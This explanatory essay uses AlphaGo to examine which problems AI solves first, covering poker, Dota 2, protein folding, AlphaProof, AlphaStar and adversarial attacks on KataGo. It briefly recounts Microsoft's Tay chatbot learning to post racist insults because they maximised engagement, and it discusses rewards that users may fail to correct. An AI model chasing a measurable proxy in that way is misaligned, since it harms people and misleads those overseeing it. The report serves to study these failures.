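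Self-play also provided an opponent of the right strength. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI explained that whenever the program discovers something, its opponent immediately uses the discovery against it. The practice gets harder as the program improves, without anyone having to design it. For problems without an opponent, researchers have to find suitable practice some other way.

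The same article quoted researchers who doubted that the method would spread far. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called games "a very, very unusual thing". He said the goal was one difficulty, because a game program maximises its score, but a self-driving car has to get its passenger to the right place while obeying the law and weighing the value of human life. He gave the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot whose goal was to engage people on Twitter. Tay learned to post racist insults because they did this best, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day.

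Chelsea Finn, then using AI to control robot arms at Berkeley, pointed out that all the successes had come in settings a computer could simulate perfectly. Simulation can teach a robot arm basic physics, but it misses the details of contact between surfaces, so screwing a cap onto a bottle takes practice in the real world. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, added that a perfect model of an environment is very different from a learned estimate of one, especially when the environment is complex.

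These objections were correct about what AlphaZero's method requires. They were less useful for predicting which problems AI would solve next, because a problem that doesn't suit one method may suit another. Quanta Magazine also reported hopes that self-taught systems might learn to fold proteins by treating the task as a game, and that chatbots might learn by talking to themselves. Both protein folding and chatbots improved dramatically within about five years, but mostly through other methods.

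### Eight target problems compared

The table below compares eight target problems with Go. The entries are rough judgements. "Not needed" means that the successful system learned without human examples.

| Target problem | Exact rules | Full information | Discrete moves, short episodes | Fast, faithful simulator | Clear result | Many examples to learn from | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
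| Chess and shogi | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | AlphaZero beat the best specialised programs in 2017 |
| Two-player poker | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Not needed | A program beat top professionals in January 2017 |
| Dota 2, a team video game | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Not needed | A program beat the world champions in 2019, in a restricted version |
| Protein structure | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Predictions have rivalled experiments for most proteins tested since 2020 |
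| Olympiad proofs | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | AI reached silver-medal standard in 2024 and gold in 2025 |
| Software | Partly | Partly | No | Mostly | Partly | Yes | AI agents write and test a great deal of code, but judge less well what is worth building |
| Dialogue | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Fluent conversation has been routine since about 2022 |
| Robot manipulation | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | No | Impressive demonstrations, but no dependable general skill |

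The number of features a problem shares with Go would have been a poor guide to the order of these successes. Dialogue has only one of the seven features, yet computers conversed fluently before they won an olympiad medal. The table makes more sense as a record of two routes to success. A system can practise against a reliable test that is easy to run, as AlphaZero did, or learn from a large stock of existing examples, as dialogue systems did. Robot manipulation lacks both a faithful simulator and a comparable stock of examples, which helps explain why it has lagged.

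Chess was the closest match to Go, and AlphaZero's method carried over almost unchanged. The search method mattered as well as the neural network. Earlier researchers had used neural networks in chess programs with conventional search, but programs with faster, hand-built formulas beat them. Silver and colleagues suggest that conventional search does worse with a network because it follows the single best line of play, so one large error by the network can lead to a bad move. Monte Carlo tree search averages many of the network's judgements, so the errors tend to cancel out. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. Its success in chess is little help in forecasting new abilities, though, because computers had surpassed human chess players twenty years earlier.

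### Poker and Dota 2

In January 2017, ten months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a program called Libratus beat four professional poker players at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, finishing 20 days of play $1.7 million ahead. Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, used a different method from AlphaGo.

AlphaGo's kind of search fails at poker because of the hidden cards. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain the problem with a simple game:

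1. A coin lands heads or tails, and only player 1 sees it.
2. Player 1 may sell the coin, which earns $0.50 on average if it shows heads and loses $0.50 if it shows tails.
3. Otherwise player 2 guesses how it landed. Player 1 loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong.

Player 2 does best by guessing heads 25% of the time and tails 75%. If the coin shows heads, player 1 then earns an average of 0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $1 = $0.50 by playing on, the same as by selling. If it shows tails, player 1 loses an average of $0.50 either way. If the sale values are swapped, so that tails earns $0.50 and heads loses it, player 2's best plan becomes 75% heads and 25% tails. Player 2 guesses only after player 1 has decided not to sell, so the best mix of guesses depends on payoffs in a part of the game that neither player entered. A search that looks only forward from the current position can't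 find that mix.

No-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so Libratus began by solving a simplified version. It used counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program repeatedly plays both sides of a game and shifts towards the choices that would have earned more. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of the program's strategies approaches an equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. According to *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018), Libratus used the resulting plan as a lookup table for the first half of each hand. In the second half, it computed a more detailed strategy during play. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes how it also computed responses to its opponents' actual moves and added them to its plan.

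Libratus and AlphaGo both learned by simulating play against themselves, but their algorithms had little else in common. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2018) later replaced the tables in Libratus's method with neural networks for large games.

AlphaGo's approach eventually worked for poker too. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) presented ReBeL, which turns a game with hidden cards into one with full information by treating each player's probability of holding each possible hand as part of the position. If both players know each other's strategies, they can both calculate these probabilities, so nothing relevant to the search stays hidden. ReBeL then trains by self-play and search, much as AlphaZero does, and it beat a top professional. A prediction in March 2016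 that AI would soon beat top poker players would have come true within a year, but a prediction that AlphaGo's method would do it would have taken four years. Both games have a clear score and take little compute to simulate, and several methods could use these features.

The video game Dota 2 was a test of self-play with hidden information and long games. Two teams of five fight over a map, and each team sees only part of it. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. A game lasted about 20,000 steps for the program, and at each step it chose from at least 8,000 actions.

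OpenAI Five's network chose each action directly, without tree search, and a standard algorithm adjusted the network to favour actions that turned out better than expected. It played its current self in 80% of training games and older versions in the rest. OpenAI trained it for ten months with about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than half of Carey's estimate for AlphaGo Zero. So games more than a hundred times as long as Go did not need more computation than the most computationally intensive Go program.

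In Dota 2, Berner and colleagues at OpenAI had to make up for some of what Go had provided. It is hard to tell from a win after 20,000 steps which steps mattered, so they added smaller rewards for events such as collecting resources. They chose these rewards from their own knowledge of the game and found them important for training. They also wrote fixed rules for buying items, gave the program game data instead of the image on the screen, and allowed only 17 of the 117 characters. The game's publisher kept changing the rules, and OpenAI moved the program to a new version eight days before the championship match. The team modified the trained network more than twenty times to keep up with such changes and its own. In games against the public, the program lost 42 of 7,257, but 3,140 of its wins were games that opponents had abandoned.

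Hidden information, long games and a huge choice of actions did not stop OpenAI from succeeding at Dota 2, though a year earlier a pessimist could have cited them as reasons to expect a long wait. The game's own software gave OpenAI a perfect simulator, which meets the condition Finn had set. DeepMind also reached professional level at StarCraft II, a game with similar difficulties, in 2019.

### Protein structure and the claim that Go led to it

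Protein structure is the most important test of the forecasts based on AlphaGo, because it is a scientific problem and DeepMind turned to it soon after the match. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the task is to predict the three-dimensional shape it will take. Hassabis presents the problem as the next step after Go.

Protein folding resembled Go in some ways. As Quanta Magazine noted in 2018, chemists knew the physics roughly well enough to calculate particular cases, but a protein has too many possible shapes to try them all. Players of the online game Foldit had been earning points for stable structures since 2008, and a machine might learn the same way, by trying to beat its own best score.

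*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the system that succeeded, AlphaFold 2, which instead learned from structures that laboratories had already determined and deposited in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. For each protein, the network takes the sequence of amino acids and related sequences from other organisms, which help because parts of a protein that touch tend to change together as it evolves. The network predicts where the atoms go, and training reduces the distance between its prediction and the measured structure. This is supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers, and AlphaFold 2 does it without an opponent or tree search.

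One stage of training looks a little like self-play. The team had a trained network predict structures for about 350,000 sequences with no measured structure, kept its most confident predictions, and trained a new network on these along with the laboratory data. This improved accuracy considerably. But the rules of Go determine who won a game, whereas here the team chose which predictions to trust using only the network's own confidence. Jumper and colleagues report that the design reached high accuracy with the laboratory data alone.

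In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2's predictions of a protein's backbone had a typical error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's typical error was 2.8 ångströms. By then, experimenters had determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, often spending months or years on one. *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* credits the growth of this archive with making ambitious machine-learning methods possible. AlphaFold 2 relied mainly on recorded examples, which AlphaGo Zero had shown to be unnecessary in Go.

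Hassabis's claim therefore holds better as history than as an account of the method. The victory in Seoul convinced DeepMind's leaders that their technology was ready for science, and they had the money and staff to act on that belief. Three of AlphaFold 2's 34 authors, including Hassabis, had also signed the 2016 AlphaGo paper. Both systems used deep neural networks, but so did most successful AI of the period. A forecaster in 2016 who reasoned from AlphaGo would have been right to expect progress on proteins, but the size of the data bank and the regular blind test, which gave researchers a clear target, were better reasons to expect it.

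### AlphaProof and the proof checker

Mathematical proof is much closer to Go when a computer can check it. In the programming language Lean, a mathematician writes a proof as a series of steps called tactics, and a small trusted program checks that the proof follows from the axioms. Lean thus has exact rules, a simulator and an unambiguous result. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a proof-writing system that DeepMind trained using Lean.

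AlphaProof keeps AlphaZero's central loop. A network takes the current state of a proof, proposes tactics and estimates how much work remains. Tree search tries the tactics in Lean, and the network learns from the attempts that succeed. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, which favours short proofs.

The team had to change or add several things that Go had not required:

- A game of Go always starts from an empty board, but a prover needs a supply of problems. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into some 80 million Lean statements. A bad translation still made a usable exercise, because the system could try to prove or disprove whatever the statement said.
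- Go offers a fixed list of moves, whereas a tactic is a piece of text with endless possible variations. The search therefore considers a sample of tactics that the network proposes, and draws more where the search looks promising.
- Some tactics split a goal into parts that all need proof. The search has to solve every part, and treats the hardest part as the measure of the whole.
- Random play would almost never produce a proof. AlphaProof first learned from 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code and mathematics, and then from about 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs.

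For its hardest problems, AlphaProof generates many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on those before returning to the original. This replaces some of the well-matched practice that an opponent provides in Go. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, human experts first translated the problems into Lean. AlphaProof proved three of the six, spending two to three days on each one it solved by training on variants, and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, which was silver-medal level and one point short of gold.

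Even with a reliable checker, AlphaProof did much better in some areas of mathematics than in others. Its best success rates on past olympiad problems were 76% in number theory and 73% in algebra, but only 20% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. AlphaProof is still the best evidence that AlphaGo's method could work beyond games, and its success depended on the features it shared with Go. A forecaster looking for problems where success could be tested exactly and with little computation would have ranked formal proof near the top.

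### Verifiable tasks and language models

Developers have since used part of the recipe to train language models. A model first learns from a vast amount of human text. It then attempts many verifiable tasks, which are tasks whose answers a computer can check easily and reliably, such as a sum with a known answer or a program with tests. Training makes the answers that pass the check more likely. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, released in 2025, showed how much this could improve reasoning. Hubert and colleagues note that such models improve steadily each time developers multiply the computation used in training or in answering.

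This resembles AlphaGo in two ways. The model learns from a result that comes from outside the system, so it can surpass the examples it began with. It can also trade computation in training for computation in use. AlphaGo gets stronger by searching for longer, and a reasoning model often does better by writing a longer chain of thought. By 2025, general language models had reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad.

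Language models differ from AlphaGo Zero in how they learn from a result. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo in 2026 with help from AI coding tools, explained the difference in Dwarkesh Patel's *Eric Jang* (2026). Suppose two nearly identical Go programs play 100 games of 300 moves, and one wins 51 to 49 because of a single better move. For a simple learner that copies the winner's moves, only one of the 30,000 moves holds a useful lesson, and the learner has no way to identify it. Language models face this problem when a checker marks only the final answer, which may follow more than 100,000 tokens of reasoning. AlphaGo Zero avoided it because its search gave the network a better target at every move, so training didn't depend on identifying the move that had won the game.

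Patel added that right-or-wrong feedback gives a model very little information when the model rarely succeeds. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 100,000. Training on text that contains the word provides log₂(100,000), or about 16.6, bits of information. If the model instead has to guess and learns only whether it was right, it gains about 0.0002 bits per guess on average. When the chance of success is 50%, both methods provide one bit.

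Reinforcement learning on language therefore works best once a model already succeeds fairly often, and training on human text gets it to that point. In Go, even two programs playing at random produce a winner, so self-play can start without human examples. This is a second reason not to assume that other systems can do without human data as AlphaGo Zero did.

Researchers have also tried to give language models AlphaGo's tree search, with limited success. The search favours moves it has seldom tried, so it depends on visiting the same options repeatedly. A language model has so many possible continuations that it will probably never produce the same line of thought twice. A half-finished argument is also harder to judge than a half-finished game. Jang did not rule out that the idea could return, and thought it suited mathematics better than a business negotiation, because in mathematics one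 can back up and try another path.

Jang's own project shows how far software shares Go's features. His final training run cost about $3,000, although he made it much cheaper by training against KataGo, an existing strong Go program. He found that coding models were very good at running experiments and at tuning a program to improve a measured score, but worse at deciding which experiment to try next or when to give up on an idea. He was using models from the first half of 2026 and expected that stronger ones might change this. Still, the split matches the table, because the models did best where a score measured their success.

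### How far learning from experience can extend

David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, expect the approach to spread well beyond tasks with automatic checkers. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI is running out of high-quality human data and that imitation alone cannot take a system past what people already know. They expect future systems to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, over months or years, and they cite AlphaProof as an early example.

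Silver and Sutton accept that the game-playing programs worked on closed problems with precise rewards, but they argue that the world is full of measurable signals. An assistant meant to improve someone's fitness could learn from heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and one that teaches a language could learn from exam results. A second neural network would combine such measurements into a reward, and the user's feedback would correct the network when the results were unwelcome. People would then set goals in general terms instead of writing a scoring rule for each task.

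This would make many more problems resemble Go, but something measurable isn't necessarily the right goal, as with Tay's engagement figures. User feedback can correct a bad reward only if users notice the problem, which is harder when the harm is slow or they can't understand the work. Real experience also arrives slowly. AlphaZero could play 21 million games of Go in a day and a half, while it might take months to find out whether a fitness assistant's advice had worked. Patel pointed out that even with software, an agent may have to work for two days before anyone can tell whether it did the job properly, so each lesson takes far more computation.

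Some goals have no obvious measure. Patel asked how an automatic system in 2015 could have recognised that the first paper on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training, was more important than any other paper with a graph. Jang said his intuition was that skills from quick, checkable problems might carry over to slower ones, as he believed DeepMind's experience with games had helped it build language models. AlphaProof's developers raise the same difficulty in mathematics, where Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but not that the theorem was worth proving, and they call mathematical taste an open research question. If Silver and Sutton are right, progress on such problems will depend on finding rewards that stay reliable under heavy training. AlphaGo's record can't show how long that will take, because the rules of Go already defined the reward.

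## What winning at StarCraft and Go shows about a system's abilities

In November 2016, eight months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, DeepMind announced a research project on the video game StarCraft II with its maker, Blizzard. The project directly tested the forecast that AI would soon win at a harder game than Go. Two years later, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat a leading professional 5–0. The forecast had come true quickly, but players and researchers disagreed about what the win showed.

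### Why StarCraft II was harder than Go

In a standard competitive StarCraft match, two players each start with a small base and a few workers. They gather resources, construct buildings, research technology and raise armies, and a player who loses every building loses the game. Each player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and need different strategies.

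StarCraft players see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they have to scout to learn what the opponent is building. Both players act continuously instead of taking turns. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, count about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, compared with at most 361 in Go, because an action specifies what to do, which units should do it, and where. A ten-minute game involves thousands of actions, and an early choice of building may not matter until the armies meet. StarCraft has about 10¹⁶⁸⁵ possible states, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), while Go has roughly 10¹⁷².

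Self-play also works less well in StarCraft. As in rock-paper-scissors, strategy A can beat B and B can beat C, while C beats A. A program that trains only against its latest version may cycle through these strategies forever, forgetting how to beat the ones it no longer meets. Some good strategies are very hard to find by trial and error. A program that fights well with ground units will do worse when it first tries aircraft, so training steers it away from them before it learns to use them well.

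### How DeepMind trained AlphaStar

DeepMind dealt with these problems by combining human examples with a more elaborate form of self-play:

1. A neural network learned to predict players' actions from 971,000 recorded games by people in the top 22% of the rankings. It also received a summary of each player's strategy, including the first 20 buildings and units, so that it learned many styles of play. After further training on 16,000 games won by very strong players, it was better than 84% of ranked players.
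2. Copies of this network then played each other, and training favoured the actions that led to wins. A penalty for drifting too far from the human-trained network helped to keep a variety of strategies in use.
3. The copies played in a league with three kinds of agent. Three main agents, one for each race, tried to beat everyone. Three "main exploiters" looked only for weaknesses in the current main agents, and six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared. The league also kept frozen copies of earlier versions, and had almost 900 players by the end.

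Main agents played half of their games against past opponents, and met the difficult ones most often. If an agent had beaten an opponent in a fraction *w* of their games, its chance of meeting that opponent was proportional to (1 − *w*)^*p*, where a larger *p* favours hard opponents more strongly. With *p* = 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time.

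The human games were essential. In a simplified experiment, an agent trained without them reached a rating of only 149, compared with 1,540 for the full method and 418 for the game's "very easy" built-in opponent. AlphaGo Zero had shown two years earlier that a Go program could do without human examples, but a forecaster who expected the same of StarCraft would have been wrong, at least about this method.

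### The matches and the dispute over speed

In December 2018, an early version of AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 and then Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. Wünsch was a Zerg specialist playing as Protoss, the only race AlphaStar had learned. Komincz was one of the world's strongest Protoss players. DeepMind revealed the results on 24 January 2019, and that day Komincz beat a new version in a live game.

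In *AlphaStar* (January 2019), DeepMind attributed the program's ten wins to better decisions rather than faster clicking. The program averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either opponent, and took about a third of a second to react. Many players objected that the average was misleading, because AlphaStar controlled its armies with a speed and precision no human could match.

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, investigated the complaint for AI Impacts. He measured the most actions per minute that players sustained over five seconds, both in AlphaStar's games against Komincz and in 15 games between professionals. In one game, Komincz peaked at 615 actions a minute and AlphaStar at 495. But Komincz reached his peak early in the game by switching between his workers and a building without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar reached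 its peak in battle, where nearly every action was precise and useful. Professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 in combat, and Korzekwa found no clear case above about 450. AlphaStar averaged more than 500 for over five seconds on six occasions.

Korzekwa concluded that this advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the result. He had expected the comparison to be easy, since the game records every command, but found it hard to tell which commands mattered. Holding down a key to train a dozen units can register as many actions as a dozen careful clicks. AlphaStar also saw at once everything visible to its units, whereas people see one screen at a time and use some of their actions to move the view.

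The version that lost the live game had to move a camera and had trained for only half as long as the ones that beat Komincz in December. Korzekwa suspected that these handicaps explained most of the loss, but he could not rule out that every version had flaws a skilled player would find within a few games.

### The result under tighter limits

For its next test, DeepMind gave AlphaStar a camera and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds. Wünsch judged the new conditions fair, though by then he was on the team and an author of its paper. In training experiments, much stricter limits made the program weaker, but so did removing the limit. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that without a limit it spent more effort on refining its control of units and less on learning varied strategies. These results are some evidence that the final version did not depend on superhuman speed.

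AlphaStar then played anonymously on the European server. It reached Grandmaster level with all three races, above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players, so up to 180 people could still have ranked above it. One viewer who went through its Grandmaster-level games found that it won about 55% of those against grandmasters.

AlphaStar's ratings allow a rough comparison with the earlier matches. They were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. To check their method, Vinyals and colleagues also calculated a rating for Wünsch, which was 6,334. In their model, a player with a rating lead of *d* has about a Φ(*d*/568) chance of winning, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. AlphaStar's chance of beating Wünsch in a game would therefore have been about 46% with its Protoss rating and 19% with its Zerg rating. The early version had beaten him 5–0. Its limits were looser,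 but it also had the advantage of training for a single race on a single map, and he was not playing his usual race.

In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020), AI Impacts estimates that programs took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level, compared with more than 30 in Go. The starting date is uncertain, because it rests on private discussions with people who write StarCraft programs. Progress was also less steady than in Go. According to Vinyals and colleagues, no program before AlphaStar had beaten even strong casual players, which means much of the improvement came during DeepMind's two-year project. Yet the 20 people Korzekwa informally surveyed had, on average, expected this level of play only nine months later than it came. Some had probably brought their forecasts forward after learning that DeepMind was working on the game.

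### The argument over causal reasoning

Days after DeepMind published the Grandmaster result, orthonormal, a user of the discussion site LessWrong, posted *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* (2019). RL stands for reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Orthonormal credited DeepMind with a real advance, because AlphaStar had learned useful concepts such as "stay out of the range of that unit" in an enormous space of possibilities. But orthonormal argued that AlphaStar used hardly any strategy, because it carried out a few build orders (planned sequences of buildings and units) very well but reacted weakly to its opponents' actions.

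In orthonormal's view, AlphaStar could not reason that "if I did X, they could do Y, so I had better do something else". It learned to avoid X only if some agent in the league happened to discover Y. The league's Zerg agents had settled on early attacks, so its Terran and Protoss agents never practised against a Zerg opponent that played for the late game. In one game AlphaStar trapped its own units behind its factories. It could have lifted the buildings out of the way, but it destroyed one and immediately began rebuilding it in the same place.

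Orthonormal also wrote that AlphaStar almost never beat the very best players, and that DeepMind was giving up while appearing to claim victory. David Silver had said the lab "may rest at this point". Orthonormal believed that known reinforcement learning methods could never produce genuine causal reasoning, and called this the biggest known gap on the way to AGI.

Christiano replied that causal reasoning is just another type of computation, which training could eventually find. He pointed out that AlphaGo Zero's network played at a professional level without any tree search, even in positions that had not come up in training, and asked how this differed from the reasoning that orthonormal found missing. He accepted that trial and error would be a slow way to find such computations. He thought the important questions were how large a network would have to be to compete with a human and whether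 it could learn mostly by copying people. He guessed that it would need between a trillion and a quadrillion adjustable weights, compared with about 140 million in AlphaStar.

Another commenter objected that AlphaGo Zero's network had learned from the results of tree search, which explores many lines of play that never occur in a game, and that StarCraft offered nothing similar to learn from. Christiano thought that search made training more stable and perhaps ten times faster, but did not change what a network could learn in principle.

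A newer AlphaStar soon won four of five games against Serral, the 2018 world champion, and orthonormal withdrew the claim that DeepMind had given up. The criticism of AlphaStar's strategy held up better. In the game it lost, AlphaStar kept building units suited to stopping an early attack while Serral's late-game army destroyed them. Another player at the same event reportedly won seven of ten games and had largely worked out the program's habits by the end.

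Unlike Go programs, StarCraft programs have not since become much better than human players. *Adaptive Command* (2025) lists successors that did well against master- and grandmaster-level players, roughly the level AlphaStar had already reached. Half of Korzekwa's respondents had expected that within about two years, a program that saw only the screen and acted at human speed would be clearly better than the best humans. None of these successors meets that standard.

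On the broader question, Christiano's side has done much better. In a later review of the post, orthonormal wrote that the language model GPT-3 did not appear to have anything like a causal model either. Developers have since used imitation and reward to train much larger language models, which solve olympiad problems and find faults in programs. Both tasks involve working out what would follow if one step were different. The models needed no special mechanism for causal reasoning, and AlphaStar's network already included a transformer, the design behind language models. Whether the models reason or only imitate the behaviour of something that reasons makes little difference to a forecast of which problems they will solve.

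Language models' progress in other areas has not yet made them strong at StarCraft. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), models had one hour to write a program that plays the original StarCraft. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, produced programs that won only 7% of their games against three top human-written programs. The benchmark partly tests fast programming, and McPheeters accepts that the time limit held the models back. Tests in which a language model plays StarCraft II directly are often easier than a real match. *Orak* (2025), for example, pauses the game while the model generates its next action.

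Orthonormal was largely right about AlphaStar but wrong to draw conclusions about known methods in general from it, because one program's weaknesses are poor evidence of what a larger program can learn from different data.

### Superhuman Go programs that lost to a simple trick

AlphaStar never dominated StarCraft, so its blind spots could just mean that it needed more training. Go is a better test because the best Go programs are far stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat one of them, KataGo.

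Their program, the adversary, began with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. The team trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones that searched further ahead. The adversary could make only legal moves, but it could query KataGo's network without limit, which gave it a large advantage over a normal opponent.

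The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It did so by tricking KataGo into passing, and so ending the game, before it had removed some stones that stopped it from scoring its territory. Those stones mattered only because Go programs use Tromp–Taylor scoring, so this win owed little to skill. The team blocked the trick and trained again, using 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training had taken. The new adversary won most of its games however far KataGo looked ahead:

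| KataGo's search (simulations per move) | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. Running 10 million takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

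The adversary loses to amateurs, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. This is a problem for Elo ratings, which assume that strength can be put on a single scale. On that scale, the adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo would normally mean it was about 620 points stronger. A program's rating predicts its results against opponents like those it has already met, but the prediction can be badly wrong for an opponent that plays very differently.

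People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who worked on the study, learned it from the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players used the same trick to beat several other leading Go programs.

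KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary stopped working, but further training restored its win rate to 47% against KataGo with 4,096 simulations. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly:

- After KataGo had trained on many more of these positions, a retrained adversary won up to 92% of its games, and still won 56% when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. Another adversary found a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and lost a large group as a result.
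- The team put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained against them. It learned to beat the earlier attackers, but the last one won up to 90% of its games. A separate attacker that used less than 5% of KataGo's training computation won 81% at 512 simulations, though only 4% at 4,096.
- KataGo's developer had suggested that its type of network judged groups of stones too locally to understand large rings. The team trained a new program around a transformer, and it lost 78% of its games to a retrained adversary.

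These defences did increase the computation needed for attacks, and training against any one fixed attack took little computation. But KataGo seems to have learned each pattern separately, without the general idea that a ring of stones can be captured, which people can easily teach to a novice. Since the type of network has been ruled out, Tseng and colleagues think the most likely cause is self-play, because a program that only plays opponents like itself may never face one that exploits its weaknesses.

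AlphaStar's exploiters were meant to prevent this, and both Go papers mention its league as a possible remedy. Nobody has shown that the league works against a determined attacker. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their anonymous online games did not measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

Comparing KataGo with people is not entirely fair. No human champion has had to face an opponent who practised against an unchanging copy of them, and a champion who lost to a trick would start to avoid it after a game or two. KataGo repeats its mistake because its weights stay fixed during play. Still, developers often release AI systems with fixed weights, and the trick worked for people who had only watched some games.

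### Which abilities a win establishes

A win shows that a program can choose good actions in the situations its opponents create, given the controls and information it had in the match. AlphaStar at StarCraft II and OpenAI Five at Dota 2 showed that programs can play at a professional level despite hidden information and thousands of decisions per game.

It is harder to say how the program manages this. Korzekwa thought AlphaStar showed either that AI could plan ahead, balance priorities and develop working tactics, or that some tasks that seem to require these abilities can be done well without them. The match result fits both explanations. Telling them apart requires testing the program in situations its training did not cover, and AlphaStar's evaluation mostly left out such situations. Blizzard changed the set of maps a few weeks before the online games, and DeepMind tested the program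 only on the four maps it had already learned.

How much these untested abilities matter depends on the target problem. A system that looks for mathematical proofs can have many blind spots and still be useful, because a checker rejects its mistakes and one valid proof is enough. A system that guards a computer network faces attackers who can search for its weakest point, so its average performance is a poor guide to how well it will protect the network. KataGo's record supports optimism about the first kind of problem much more than the second.

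## Why some problems are solved first: reward against effort

However capable AI methods become, someone still has to apply them to a problem, and people choose problems partly for what a solution would bring them. AI may therefore solve problems roughly in order of their reward-to-effort ratio, which is the money, prestige or knowledge a solution brings its solvers, divided by the labour, computing power and data it takes. If so, how hard people find a task would be a poor guide to when machines will master it.

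### A model with five problems

Suppose problem *i* has a reward *R*ᵢ and would take effort *E*ᵢ to solve in year 0. The effort halves every *h* years as computers get cheaper and methods improve. Serious work starts when the ratio of reward to effort reaches a threshold *k*, and a solution follows soon afterwards. The number of years until work starts is then

*t*ᵢ = *h* · log₂(*k* · *E*ᵢ / *R*ᵢ)

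Doubling the effort a problem requires delays its solution by *h* years, and doubling the reward brings it forward by *h* years. Owen Cotton-Barratt, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled research in a similar way. He compared researchers who take problems in descending order of benefit-to-cost ratio with researchers who take the easiest first.

The table applies the formula to five problems, with *h* = 2 and *k* = 1. All the numbers are invented.

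| Problem | Reward | Effort in year 0 | Effort ÷ reward | Serious work starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous board game | 40 | 40 | 1 | Year 0 |
| Routine programming | 400 | 1,600 | 4 | Year 4 |
| Drug design | 800 | 6,400 | 8 | Year 6 |
| Household robot | 1,000 | 32,000 | 32 | Year 10 |
| Obscure puzzle game | 1 | 64 | 64 | Year 12 |

The puzzle game takes only slightly more effort than the board game, but work on it starts twelve years later because hardly anyone gains from a solution. Drug design takes a hundred times as much effort as the puzzle game and still comes six years sooner.

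### Two opposite errors

People attempted the easier and better rewarded problems first, so the remaining problems look easier than they are when judged by the solved ones. At the end of year 6, when the first three problems have been solved, the household robot still takes 4,000 in effort for a reward of 1,000, and work on it will not start for another four years. A forecaster who assumes that the robot will take as much effort as the first three problems did on average would expect serious work to begin at once, because that average was 2,680 in year 0 and three halvings have reduced it to 335.

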